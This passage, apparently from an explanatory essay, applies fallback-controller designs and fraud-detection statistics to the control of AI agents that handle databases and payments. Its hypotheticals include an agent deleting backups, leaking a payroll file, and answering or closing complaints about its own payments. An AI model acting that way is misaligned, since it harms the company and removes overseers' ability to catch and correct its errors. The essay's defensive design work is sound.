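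A similar system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues describe how he passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, which then dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A program that tracked the plane's path levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the Boeing 777 airliner uses the idea too, with a complex main controller and a second one based on the simpler rules of the older 747.

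The guarantee depends on the model of the machine. If a wet road halves the car's braking force, the car needs 120 metres to stop, and a handover at 63 metres is too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the design does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

#### A fallback for an AI agent

A company can use the same principle by approving an action only if its fallback would still work afterwards. For example, if a coding agent maintains a customer database, the fallback could be a short script that cuts off the agent's access and restores the latest backup. The checker lets the agent change the database as long as a tested backup less than an hour old exists on a machine the agent can't write to. It refuses any request to delete the backup or stop the backup program, even though neither action damages the database. The agent may make changes the checker can't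 judge, and the company loses at most about an hour of work plus any work done before somebody notices the damage. The company also has to keep older backups, in case the damage goes unnoticed for longer than an hour.

The fallback sometimes has to do more than refuse. Refusing every action never breaks a safety rule of the kind Schneider studied, but those rules cover only the program's own actions. An aircraft in a dive keeps falling if its computer just ignores the pilot. An agent that stops halfway through moving the supplier records can leave some suppliers in both systems and others in neither, so the fallback must finish the move or reverse it.

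Irreversible actions don't fit this design. Once the agent has emailed the payroll file to a stranger, no script can undo the disclosure. *L3M* accordingly treats undo as restoring the agent's own state, not as recalling anything the outside world has already seen. Every state after the email is outside *R*, so a simple controller could have helped only before it was sent, and the gate has to be right the first time. For such actions, a company needs a narrow list of what the agent may do, a delay during which somebody can still cancel, or a maximum loss that it can bear.

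### How employers find fraud

Employers' methods for finding what their approvals let through are often slow. In ACFE's fraud survey, a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13%, account reconciliation about 5%, and automatic monitoring only a few per cent. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

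These figures come from many kinds of organisation, including banks. When approval failed, employers depended heavily on somebody noticing and speaking up. In more than half of the cases, the main weakness was a missing control or one that somebody had overridden. The figures don't measure how many frauds approval prevented, because a fraud that an approver stops at once may never reach an investigator.

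Frauds tend to cost more the longer they go undetected. Those that employers caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years. Some of this difference may be because large frauds are better hidden. ACFE also found that active methods, such as surveillance, can uncover fraud up to four times as fast as waiting for a confession or a call from the police.

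Human fraudsters also work slowly. The typical scheme in the survey cost $9,400 a month. The agent that can make 200 payments of £10,000 an hour could lose more in a few minutes than a typical fraudster takes in a year. If it ran day and night for 12 months before anyone noticed, the bound on the loss would be about £17.5 billion. A company that gives an agent that speed needs a faster detection system than one built for people.

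Replacing staff with an agent also removes some of the people who might have noticed a problem. A clerk who sees invoices from a supplier with no warehouse may tell a manager, while five payment agents running on the same model may all accept the invoices without comment. Customers and suppliers can still complain, so the company should give them a way to reach a person and prevent the agent from answering or closing complaints about its own payments.
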